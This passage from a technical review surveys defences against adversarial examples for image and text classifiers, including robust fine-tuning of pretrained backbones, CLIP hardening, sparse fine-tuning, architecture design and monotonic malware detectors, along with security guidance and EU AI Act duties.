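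The weights in the average limit how much damage an attacker can do through the standard network. Suppose the robust network's probabilities get a weight of 0.8 and the standard network's get 0.2. If the robust network gives "cat" a probability at least 0.25 higher than any other class, "cat" leads by at least 0.2 after weighting. The standard network can reduce that lead by at most 0.2, even if it gives another class a probability of 1, so it cannot put another class ahead. When the robust network's lead is smaller, the standard network can change the result, and on clean pictures it is usually right.

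On CIFAR-100, mixing raised clean accuracy from 75.2% to 83.1%, while robust accuracy under attacks designed for the combination fell from 42.7% to 41.8%. This is a far better tradeoff than adjusting β in TRADES. Mixing requires no retraining, but it means running two networks instead of one.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies the values inside a single robust network. For each internal feature, it records the average over the training pictures and how much the feature usually varies. When a new picture produces a value close to the average, the method replaces that value with the average, and it leaves larger deviations unchanged. Small deviations carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can combine many of them.

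| Setting | Clean accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% → 93.60% | 73.71% → 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% → 75.13% | 42.67% → 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.92% → 78.80% | 59.56% → 62.12% |

These gains put the modified networks at the top of RobustBench, while clean accuracy fell by about a tenth of a point. The gains may be overstated, because replacing a range of values with a single number makes the gradient zero across that range, as rounding does in JPEG compression, and this can make gradient-based attacks fail. AutoAttack's gradient-free part reduces this risk, but a better adaptive attack could still remove an improvement of only two points. Even if the whole gain is real, adversarial training supplied 73.7 of the 75.3 points on CIFAR-10.

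## Can a trained model be hardened by further training?

Most people who need an image classifier download a backbone, a network someone else has pretrained on a large collection of pictures, rather than train one from scratch. They then fine-tune it, which means giving it a new last layer for their own classes and training it briefly on their own pictures. Robust fine-tuning uses adversarial training at this second stage, so it could add a defence to a model whose makers never planned one.

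Several groups have argued that robust fine-tuning works only if the backbone is already robust. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, quote the bluntest version of this claim, by Liu and colleagues (2023), who called robust pretraining "indispensable to downstream robustness". If they are right, robust fine-tuning is of little use to most people, because nearly all the backbones people download are standard, non-robust models.

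### Why full-strength attacks fail

Ngnawé and colleagues tested the claim on six standard backbones: two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt), two transformers (ViT and Swin), and two image encoders from CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web. They fine-tuned each backbone on five fairly small image datasets, one each for everyday objects (Caltech), birds, dogs, cars and aircraft. The last four are harder because their classes look alike. The aircraft dataset, for example, has 100 variants.

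The first experiments used the usual recipe, which attacks every picture at the full target budget in all 50 epochs. It worked badly even with tiny perturbations. Training at 1/255 lowered the clean accuracy of ViT and Swin by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and training at 4/255 lowered it by at least 10%. On aircraft images at 4/255, Swin ended with 7.7% clean accuracy and 4.8% robust accuracy, compared with about 1% for guessing.

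The training curves suggest that final accuracy is lower because attacks delay learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rises from the first epoch. With attacks at 4/255, clean accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech, about epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft. The longer a network took to start learning, the more accuracy it had lost by the end, with a correlation above 0.9.

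Ngnawé and colleagues think that full-strength attacks, applied before the network has adapted to the new task, distort the features it needs. The fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described could explain this, because a standard backbone relies on them heavily and attacks would leave the new last layer little to learn from. Hua and colleagues had earlier seen the same problem more clearly when they froze a standard backbone and trained only the last layer on attacked pictures. The training failed badly.

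### Raising the budget gradually

The remedy is to let the network learn the task first. Ngnawé and colleagues start with ordinary fine-tuning and then raise the training budget in a straight line. With a target budget of ε and 50 epochs, the budget in epoch t is

- 0 while t is below 12,
- ε × (t − 12)/25 from epoch 12 up to epoch 37,
- ε from epoch 37 onwards.

For a target perturbation of 4/255, the network trains on clean pictures at first, on perturbations of 1.6/255 in epoch 22, and on the full 4/255 for the last quarter of training.

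The table shows results on aircraft at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. The last column is for backbones that had adversarial training before fine-tuning.

| Architecture | Standard backbone, full budget throughout | Standard backbone, gradual budget | Robust backbone, full budget throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.4%, 2.9% | 53.1%, 11.1% | 63.1%, 41.8% |
| ViT | 6.4%, 2.8% | 58.6%, 13.2% | 63.0%, 43.3% |
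| Swin | 7.7%, 4.8% | 73.8%, 32.0% | 74.0%, 56.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.6%, 4.5% | 78.4%, 38.0% | 78.3%, 62.0% |

The gradual budget almost completely restores Swin's accuracy on clean pictures, from 7.7% to 73.8%, and raises its robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. Ngnawé and colleagues chose epochs 12 and 37 based on how Swin learned the aircraft task, so this case may overstate the method's benefit. But they used the same epochs everywhere else, and clean accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of backbone and task, at both 4/255 and 8/255.

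The gradual budget did not always raise robust accuracy. At 4/255, the old recipe gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 combinations, mostly on tasks where it had not failed. On the dogs task, for example, the gradual budget showed an ordinary tradeoff between the two kinds of accuracy, raising ViT's clean accuracy from 56.4% to 70.7% but lowering its robust accuracy from 20.0% to 15.7%.

To compare such cases, the researchers averaged each network's accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. This average rose in every combination, including ViT on dogs, where it went from 36.9% to 41.6%. But it treats every budget as equally likely, and an attacker who can use the full budget normally will.

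Raising the budget slowly matters as much as starting with clean pictures. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched directly from clean pictures to the full budget, accuracy fell back to its starting level and usually did not recover. Drawing a random budget for each epoch also failed on the harder tasks, because some large budgets came up early. A linear increase from the first epoch to the last worked nearly as well as the three-part schedule, as did an automatic version that starts raising the budget once accuracy on held-out pictures stops improving.

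The robust accuracies come from an attack with only ten steps, and AutoAttack would probably lower them somewhat. The differences between the two recipes on aircraft are so large that this is unlikely to change the comparison.

### How much a robust start still helps

Robust pretraining helps a great deal, but Liu and colleagues were wrong that it is indispensable. On the aircraft task, starting from a robust backbone instead of a standard one barely changes the clean accuracy of Swin and ConvNeXt, but it raises the robust accuracy of each by 24 points. ViT and ResNet-50 gain about 30 points of robust accuracy. The difference is smaller on Caltech, an easier task, where ConvNeXt reaches 61.5% robust accuracy from a standard backbone and 67.1% from a robust one.

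What a backbone learned in pretraining can matter more than whether it was robust. On cars at 4/255, the standard ConvNeXt from CLIP beat a robust ConvNeXt of the same general design after gradual fine-tuning, with 90.9% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy against 86.1% and 68.4%. On aircraft, the robust backbone had higher robust accuracy, at 62.0% against 50.7% for the CLIP backbone. CLIP's pretraining differs from the robust backbone's in more ways than the absence of attacks, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a robust start.

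None of these comparisons equalises total computation. The robust backbones had already undergone long, computationally intensive adversarial training, while the standard ones had only 50 epochs on a small dataset, a quarter of them on clean images. So part of the 24 to 30 points may come from the amount of adversarial training rather than its timing.

The strongest result in favour of starting early has the same difficulty. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model from scratch on images altered to fool it, using web-scale captioned data. On ImageNet, its robustness exceeded that of the best earlier models by about 20%, and it also recognised unaltered images better than the comparison models. Earlier researchers had only fine-tuned finished CLIP models for a short time, so the gain comes from far more computation and data as well as an earlier start.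 The distinction hardly matters to the owner of a finished model, who is unlikely to have the extra computation or the web-scale data.

Adding every part of a defence at the start can also do harm. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a network layer that limits the influence of extreme values. Networks that had this layer from the start did worse than networks that trained with a simpler layer for 150 epochs and switched to the new one for the last 50. The researchers attribute this to the high learning rate early in training, which made the new layer's settings unstable. With the late switch, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 52.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 43.7% with the simpler layer throughout. Both stages used adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't show that adversarial training itself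 can be added late.

### Diffusion models as backbones

Purification puts a diffusion model, trained on noise but not on attacks, in front of a classifier. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) use the diffusion model as the backbone instead. They add noise to a picture, pass it through the frozen model, and read the values at one internal layer. They then train a small classifier on those values, using only clean pictures.

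On CIFAR-10, one such system with a simple linear classifier had 77% clean accuracy and 49% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while an ordinary transformer fell to 0.3% under the same attack. The first system's accuracy was only 5% under AutoAttack, so the PGD result overstated its robustness.

A second kind of classifier, which uses attention, had a reported accuracy of 73% on clean pictures and 56% under AutoAttack. The second figure can't be right, because one of the improved versions of PGD in AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 44% by itself. The system also adds random noise to every picture, so a fair test would average over that randomness, as Lee and Kim did for DiffPure. Until someone attacks the attention version that way, there is little reason to believe it is much safer than the linear one. Yagoda and colleagues rank their systems below the best adversarially trained networks.

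### Holding on to what the model knew

Fine-tuning on attacked pictures can erase abilities that the original model had. One way to limit the damage is to keep a frozen copy of the original and penalise the new model for departing from it. If f₀ is the original model, f the one in training and x + δ an attacked picture, the penalty is

‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖₂².

Here f(x) is the list of numbers the model produces for a picture. The penalty pushes the new model's output for the attacked picture toward the old model's output for the clean one. It needs no labels, and it helps both clean and robust accuracy, because a model whose outputs for clean pictures changed would have trouble keeping the penalty small.

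Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, used this penalty to harden systems that tell a robot or a car where it is. Such a system compares the camera picture with a database of pictures taken at known places and returns the most similar one. The two systems they studied, SuperVLAD and BoQ, identified the right place for most clean pictures, but with perturbations of 1/255, neither was right more than 0.2% of the time.

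Their method, ARAFT, combines the penalty with the system's original training loss and a loss that penalizes ranking a wrong place above the right one for an attacked picture. Training begins with one clean epoch, then raises the attack budget to 4/255 over five more. The researchers decided in advance to accept a drop of at most five points on clean validation pictures. Within that limit, SuperVLAD went from zero to 47.3% under attack and BoQ from zero to 55.3%, averaged over attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. Plain adversarial training with the same attack and schedule never produced a usable version within the limit.

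The five-point limit did not hold elsewhere. The table gives SuperVLAD's accuracy on four other sets of pictures.

| Test set | Clean, original | Clean, hardened | Attacked at 2/255, hardened | Attacked at 4/255, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 92.3% | 90.7% | 76.4% | 50.1% |
| MSLS | 68.9% | 59.4% | 38.0% | 14.8% |
| Nordland | 85.7% | 68.7% | 24.7% | 3.7% |
| SPED | 90.0% | 68.9% | 45.1% | 22.4% |

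The average loss in accuracy is 12.3 points for SuperVLAD and 13.6 for BoQ. It is largest on Nordland and SPED, where seasons and lighting differ most from the training pictures. Some of the loss comes from fine-tuning itself, since a copy of SuperVLAD fine-tuned without any attacks lost 6.5 points on Nordland. Anyone who hardens a finished model should therefore measure the loss on pictures from the place where the model will be used.

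Kira and colleagues also tried to harden only part of the network. When they froze the first four or eight blocks of the backbone, accuracy under attack never rose above 0.2%, compared with 35.4% when they trained all the layers in the same short test. This supports the suspicion that Lechner and colleagues retrained too little of their first gesture network.

### Hardening CLIP

Hardening CLIP is attractive because many systems reuse it. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to produce similar vectors for a picture and its caption. To classify a picture, a user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. The user can choose any classes without further training, so one hardened image encoder could protect many applications.

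The oldest method of this kind, TeCoA, fine-tunes the encoder to classify attacked ImageNet pictures correctly. FARE uses no labels. Its attacks push the encoder's description of a picture as far as possible from its description of the clean picture, and the encoder is trained to reduce that difference. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that training on ImageNet classes wastes much of what CLIP learned from captions. Their method, AdvFLYP, returns to CLIP's original task of matching pictures with captions, using a million captioned web pictures and attacks designed to break the match. Two penalties keep the encoder close to how it was before fine-tuning.

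The table gives each method's average accuracy over 14 image datasets, from pets and food to satellite images. All the methods used the same CLIP model and a training budget of 1/255.

| Encoder | Clean | 10-step PGD at 1/255 | AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 35.9% | 33.9% |
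| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.1% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

AdvFLYP loses 6.2 points of clean accuracy and gains almost 38 points of robustness, while TeCoA loses more accuracy and gains less robustness. FARE keeps the most clean accuracy but gains less robustness. TGA-ZSR came second under PGD but had no robustness under AutoAttack, so hardened backbones need the same strong tests as filters.

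The protection also weakens quickly as the perturbation grows. AdvFLYP's accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 20.4% at 2/255 to 4.0% at 4/255. The best ImageNet model on RobustBench is 62.1% accurate at 4/255, though it only has to recognise the classes it was trained on.

As with the place-recognition systems, the hardened encoder's loss of accuracy on clean images is uneven. Accuracy on satellite images fell from 38.3% to 24.4%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, it fell by more than half, from 29.7% to 13.3%.

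### Updating only a few weights

Adversarial training of a large model takes a lot of memory as well as time, because the training program stores extra numbers for every weight it changes. LoRA, a common way to save memory, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, propose changing a small part of the original weights instead. Their method, SAFT, runs one epoch of adversarial training to find which weights have the largest loss gradients on attacked pictures, then trains only about the top 5%.

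They tested it on a ViT that had been pretrained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255.

| Fine-tuning | Share of weights trained | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no hardening | – | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| All weights | 100% | 85.0% | 41.2% |
| LoRA | 5.5% | 79.5% | 38.6% |
| SAFT | 3.6% | 82.6% | 41.6% |

SAFT matched full adversarial fine-tuning under attack but lost 2.5 points more accuracy on clean images. On two other transformers, it scored two to three points lower than full fine-tuning under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, it kept 14.3% accuracy, compared with 14.9% for full fine-tuning and 4.9% for LoRA.

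The result depends heavily on which weights are trained. Training a random 5% gave 52.3% clean accuracy and 11.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 82.6% and 44.4% for SAFT. Choosing the weights by their gradients on clean images raised clean accuracy only to 54.3%. The weights selected using different attacks overlap by at least 83%.

Kira and colleagues, by contrast, had to train every layer. The results may differ because SAFT can choose weights from any of the transformer's blocks, whereas freezing the first blocks leaves the earliest stages of processing as fragile as they were. This explanation is only a guess, since the tasks also differ.

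SAFT reduces memory use from 6.6 to 5.6 gigabytes but saves no time. Either way, 40 epochs take about 4.8 hours on one consumer graphics card, because the program still computes all the gradients. That is little computation for adversarial training, but the protection is also modest. The hardened transformers keep about 41% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below the 44.0% of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained from scratch in 2017 and far below the present record of 75.3%. They also lose 11 to 14 points of clean accuracy, more than the 7.6-point average for matched models in *VanillaBench*. The architectures and amounts of training data differ too much to attribute all of these gaps to starting adversarial training late.

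### New attacks after deployment

A model trained adversarially from the start may still need hardening later, because attackers invent new kinds of perturbation. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied this case on CIFAR-10 in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They first trained a model against ℓ2 perturbations, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs to adapt to each of three new attacks in turn: a slight warping of the picture, ℓ∞ perturbations and a change of colours.

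Fine-tuning a model against one kind of perturbation can undo some of its robustness to another. One model started with 69.7% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks but only 2.1% under warping. Fine-tuning on warped images alone raised its accuracy under warping to 54.5% but lowered its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks to 45.5%. When the model was then trained on ℓ∞ perturbations alone, its accuracy under warping fell to 11.2%.

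Dai and colleagues use two remedies. During every update, the model also trains on the old attacks, most often on those it handles worst. In both the initial training and every update, a penalty keeps the model's scores for a picture and its attacked copy close together, much as in TRADES. The penalty helped even before the model was trained on a new attack. It raised the ℓ2-trained model's accuracy under warping from 2.1% to 48.2%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and doubled the training time.

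The table compares the final model with models trained from scratch on all four attacks. "Worst case" is the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly under every attack.

| Training | Clean | Average over attacks | Worst case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, most harmful attack for each picture | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| From scratch, all attacks on each picture | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 51.6 |
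| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
| One attack after another, with both remedies | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

Hardening a model in stages gives the best average result across attacks, and only the slowest method of training from scratch beats it against the worst-case attack. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, however, training from scratch did better. Hardening in stages also takes 26.9 hours in total, twice as long as the fastest method from scratch. Its main advantage is that the model can be updated for each new attack in about three hours, though the old model remains vulnerable during that time.

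All of these updates began from a model that already had adversarial training. They show that a defended model can learn to resist further attacks, which is easier than defending a standard model.

When Dai and colleagues penalised changes in a model's scores under random noise during initial training, the model withstood unfamiliar attacks better, but applying the same penalty during later updates often lowered its worst-case accuracy.

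### Language models

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel brightness can, so an attacker can't follow the gradient in small steps. A norm such as ℓ∞ also doesn't measure how much replacing a word changes the meaning. Attacks on text classifiers usually find the words that most affect the output and replace them with near-synonyms, while a second model checks that the sentence still means roughly the same thing.

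Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, ran two attacks of this kind on ten language models with up to 2.7 billion weights, trained to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. For most of the models, ordinary further training on a related task raised the attacks' success rate more often than it lowered it, although the increase tended to be smaller in larger models. When BERT, a small model from 2018, was trained on a related task before learning to detect gender bias, its accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.8%, but the attacks' success rate rose from 43.6% to 55.8%.

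The researchers then trained BERT on the three tasks in turn, with attacked sentences making up 10% of the training data. After the last task, its accuracy under one of the attacks was 3.0 points higher for gender bias and 3.7 points higher for political bias than when it was trained without attacked sentences, but 2.5 points lower for hate speech. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by 2.0 points for gender bias, hardly changed for hate speech and rose by 5.8 points for political bias. These effects are small, and the test sets had 1,000 sentences each. The results suggest that later training can harden a text classifier a little, but they aren't evidence about large chat models, whose attackers can write anything instead of swapping synonyms.

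## What has to be decided when the model is designed?

Developers can build in robustness from the start through the model's training objective, its architecture (how its layers are sized and connected), or the design of the system that uses it. They can introduce adversarial training late, but changing the architecture usually requires retraining the network. Decisions about the surrounding system, such as who may submit inputs and what happens after a wrong answer, involve no training, but they become harder to change once customers depend on the product.

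### When adversarial training has to begin

In Ngnawé and colleagues' experiments, late hardening gave standard backbones some protection, but less than robust backbones had. Adversarial training may still work better after standard training than from the first batch. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) adversarially trained six small networks for 50 epochs at 4/255, once from random weights and once from the weights of a finished standard model. Starting from the standard model raised every network's accuracy, by 4.9 to 8.4 points on clean images and by 4.5 to 9.9 points under AutoAttack.

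Some adversarial training runs on ImageNet fail completely, and the early stages are easier for a network that already classifies clean pictures well. Starting from such a network also made it possible to use strong augmentation, which mixes, recolours and partly erases the training pictures. A ConvNeXt starting from random weights failed to train with this augmentation. When a small ConvNeXt started from weights trained on clean pictures, strong augmentation raised its robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%, and extending the training from 50 to 300 epochs raised it to 48.6%.

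The comparison shows that standard pretraining doesn't put a network at a disadvantage when long adversarial training on a large dataset follows it. It doesn't show that starting adversarial training late is better for a fixed amount of computation, because the networks that began with standard training had more training in total.

The perturbation budget can also change later. Singh and colleagues trained networks at 8/255 for 25 epochs after they had already been trained at 4/255. This was enough for their largest ConvNeXt to reach 71.7% clean and 33.2% robust accuracy at the new budget. A large transformer that other researchers trained from scratch at 8/255 for 110 epochs reached 69.2% and 28.7%. The ConvNeXt's lead may come from its architecture, since it was already more than eight points ahead of that type of transformer at 4/255.

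### Data, computation and network size

A developer needs to settle the amount of data and computation before choosing the network's size, because the best size depends on both. In their scaling experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the best combination of network size, from 6 million to 316 million weights, and amount of training data at each level of computation. With good artificial pictures, network size and training data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computation is best used for roughly three times as many weights and three times as many pictures. With poor artificial pictures, extra pictures help less, so more of the computation should go into a larger network.

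By this measure, the previous record holder on CIFAR-10 was too large. It had 267 million weights and reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same training computation, a network of 79 million weights trained on more pictures reached 71.6%, and it needs less than a third as much computation each time it is used. Developers can use an even smaller network, because halving its size from the optimum requires only about 10% more training computation for the same result.

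A network can also be too small to defend. To withstand an attacker, it has to separate not just the clean pictures of different classes but all the altered versions of them, which generally takes a more complicated decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues tested this with a tiny network for handwritten digits, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and then doubled its size repeatedly. Small networks could learn the digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training at ε = 0.3 they ended up giving the same answer for every picture, which can lower the loss under attack when a network has too little capacity for anything better. As the networks grew, their loss on attacked training pictures fell.

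Making a model larger helps much less without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that larger standard networks withstood one-step attacks somewhat better, but *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) also tried a stronger attack and found no real gain from extra width. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the failure rate drops by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. But it averages failure rates over disturbances such as random perturbations, masks and the ImageNet-C corruptions, so the result is better evidence about noise than about attackers. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) finds no correlation between the number of weights and robustness, which it judges by the spatial frequencies a network relies on.

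A network can start training below its full size. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started a ResNet-18 with internal layers a quarter of the usual width and widened them during adversarial training. Each new part at first contributes nothing to the output, so adding it doesn't immediately change the network's predictions. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The "smoothing term" is added to the training loss to penalise sharp changes, mainly around the most vulnerable pictures.

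| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Fixed size, with smoothing term | 81.7% | 56.1% |
| Grown to the same final size, with smoothing term | 82.5% | 56.5% |
| Grown where the network is most heavily used, with smoothing term | 82.4% | 56.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the training loss. Widening the network during training did no visible harm, but it added less than a point, which could be chance. Testing with AutoAttack might also rank the networks differently. The last network has 21% fewer weights than the others but needs about the same amount of computation per picture.

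### Architecture at equal size

Some architectural changes make a network much more robust without making it larger. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, replaced one simple function inside a ResNet-50. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, combined the same replacement with three other changes. The table gives their ImageNet results at 4/255 before and after the changes. Xie and colleagues measured robust accuracy with 200-step PGD, and Peng and colleagues used AutoAttack.

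| Change | Network | Weights, in millions | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth function only | ResNet-50 | 26 | 68.8% → 69.7% | 33.0% → 42.3% |
| All four changes | ResNet-50 | 26 | 63.9% → 70.2% | 35.0% → 44.1% |
| All four changes | ResNet-101 | 45 → 46 | 67.1% → 71.9% | 39.8% → 46.3% |
| All four changes | Wide ResNet-101 | 127 → 104 | 69.3% → 73.4% | 42.0% → 48.9% |

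Xie and colleagues replaced ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so close to the jump, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens nearby. This matters more in adversarial training, which uses gradients both to compute the attack and to update the weights. The best replacement was SiLU, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which has a similar shape but no sudden change of slope.

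One experiment tested which use of the gradient mattered by keeping ReLU in the network but computing some of the gradients as if the function were smooth. Doing this only for the attack raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 34.5% and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. Doing it only for the weight updates raised robust accuracy to 35.8% and clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Doing it for both raised robust accuracy to 36.9%. Extra computation was less effective, since using two attack steps instead of one added only 0.6 points of robust accuracy and training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8 points.

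The gain is unlikely to come from hidden gradients, since a smooth network also gives attackers better gradients. But it is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* found that SiLU added only about one point, other smooth functions did not reliably help, and ReLU remained a good choice. The paper also notes that the large gains on ImageNet came from training on weak attacks, which may be where better gradients help most.

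Peng and colleagues also made the network deeper and narrower. A ResNet has several stages, each with a depth (the number of blocks) and a width (the number of channels per block). They compared many randomly chosen networks by their ratio of width to depth, averaged over all stages but the last. The best had an average ratio between 7.5 and 13.5, while ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32. Their version has widths of 36, 72 and 140 and depths of 5, 8 and 13 in the first three stages, which gives ratios of 7.2, 9.0 and 10.8, or 9 on average.

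The other two changes were an input layer that shrinks the image more gradually and small add-ons that rescale each channel based on the whole image. In a test with one-step training, which takes little compute, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 30.6% to 33.9% with the new proportions, 34.9% with the input layer, 36.4% with the add-ons and 39.7% with SiLU.

After full training, the redesigned ResNet-50 was more accurate than the ordinary Wide ResNet-101 on clean pictures and under attack, though it had about a fifth as many weights. But models with similar numbers of weights can need different amounts of computation. According to Singh and colleagues, a related design called RobArch-S needs 6.3 billion operations per picture, compared with 4.1 billion for a ResNet-50 of nearly the same size.

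Good design may also matter less when training data is plentiful. For a large network on CIFAR-10, the redesign added 1.9 points of robust accuracy without extra training images, 1.3 with a million artificial images and 0.4 with 50 million.

Changes like these are hard to make afterwards. If the width and depth of every stage change, the old weights no longer fit. Replacing one layer is easier but still requires more training. Singh and colleagues put a new input layer on finished standard networks, then gave them 100 epochs of standard training before starting adversarial training. The resolution of the pictures, however, is easy to change. Their best ConvNeXt, trained on pictures 224 pixels wide, gained about a percentage point in both clean and robust accuracy when it was given pictures 256 pixels wide, although this also gave the attacker more pixels to alter.

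*Robustness as Architecture* (2025) reports that design alone, without adversarial training, made convolutional networks that rate picture quality less sensitive to attacks, and that the networks' ratings still agreed well with people's. Rating quality is a different task from classification, where the most robust networks still depend on adversarial training.

### Choosing a threat model

The input layer that Singh and colleagues tested had its largest effect on attacks the networks had not been trained on. Many modern networks first cut the picture into separate square patches. The new layer instead processes small overlapping regions, and adds few or no weights. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack with the original layer and with the new one, for networks trained from random weights on ℓ∞ perturbations only. The isotropic version of ConvNeXt cuts pictures into large patches, as a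 ViT does.

| Network | ℓ∞, budget 4/255 | ℓ2, budget 2 | ℓ1, budget 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ConvNeXt | 37.1% → 37.6% | 28.9% → 40.2% | 8.8% → 18.6% |
| Small isotropic ConvNeXt | 31.7% → 33.5% | 20.8% → 40.0% | 4.0% → 23.8% |
| Small ViT | 31.8% → 34.4% | 35.5% → 39.2% | 15.1% → 20.4% |

A developer who tested only ℓ∞ attacks would see almost no reason to change the ConvNeXt's input layer, even though the change helps a lot against attacks that use other norms. Singh and colleagues don't know why it helps so much.

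Outside image recognition, a norm is often a poor description of what attackers can do. Malware writers, for example, can add almost anything to a file, but removing the harmful part would defeat their purpose. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a design suited to this threat, the monotonic classifier.

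Suppose an ordinary detector adds 3 points for each suspicious feature in a file, subtracts 1 for each feature typical of harmless software, and flags the file if the total is above zero. A malicious file with two suspicious features scores 6, so an attacker can hide it by inserting six harmless-looking strings. Researchers fooled a commercial antivirus product in much this way. A monotonic detector has no negative weights, so nothing an attacker inserts can lower the score. The developer has to apply this rule during training, because deleting the negative weights from a finished detector would make it flag harmless files whose scores those weights had kept from rising above zero.

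Monotonic detectors are less accurate overall because they ignore signs that a file is harmless. Attackers may also still find ways to disguise the suspicious features. Hoffman reports that Microsoft's antivirus service uses three monotonic detectors alongside other kinds of detector.

The threat model also determines how much accuracy is worth giving up. In Hoffman's hypothetical, a developer chooses between a self-driving car that crashes once in a million miles and one that is harder to attack but crashes once in a hundred thousand. The second car has nine more crashes per million miles, so even if it were immune to attack, it would be safer only if attackers caused more than nine crashes per million miles in the first car.

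In cybersecurity, weak robustness and lower accuracy are both security risks. A malware detector hardened against disguised files may miss more of the malware that isn't disguised. Hoffman also warns that training on artificial attacks can leave a detector more exposed to real ones if the two differ. Because malware changes constantly, these detectors need frequent retraining, so a robustness test of one version may not apply to the next. Hoffman therefore calls for ways to certify properties that survive updates.

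### Why models are hard to patch

Programmers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines and leaving the rest alone. A model's mistakes come instead from the interaction between the training data and the training method. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security, legal and AI specialists, points out that "patching" a model may therefore mean retraining it. That can be expensive, can make the model worse on harmless inputs, and may not be possible at all.

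They expect owners to keep models with known weaknesses in service and limit the damage, instead of removing the weaknesses. When a company adapts one central model for many devices, a fix for one version may not work on the others. It can also be unclear what counts as a weakness. Someone who wears sunglasses may confuse a face-recognition system without intending to attack it.

The results on robust fine-tuning support most of this argument, since retraining made standard models only partly robust and usually lowered their clean accuracy. A developer who plans for retraining can set aside the compute, keep the training data and test in advance how much clean accuracy the model will lose.

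Hoffman compares machine learning to the early internet, whose designers put openness and efficiency before security and left defenders struggling ever since. Hoffman proposes making security part of the design and development of machine learning, beginning with realistic threat models for each application. Musser and colleagues also recommend managing security risks throughout an AI system's life.

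The 2023 *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, its US counterpart CISA and agencies in other countries, similarly advise developers to model the threats to a system at the design stage, and to consider security when they choose the model's architecture, training data and training method. The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues adds that developers usually can't maximise accuracy, robustness and fairness together, so an organisation has to decide which matters most for its purpose.

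Part of this advice is law in the EU for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to design these systems with an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security throughout their lifecycle, including measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The Act sets no minimum robust accuracy, and it lets providers achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup systems. When the Act passed in 2024, these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

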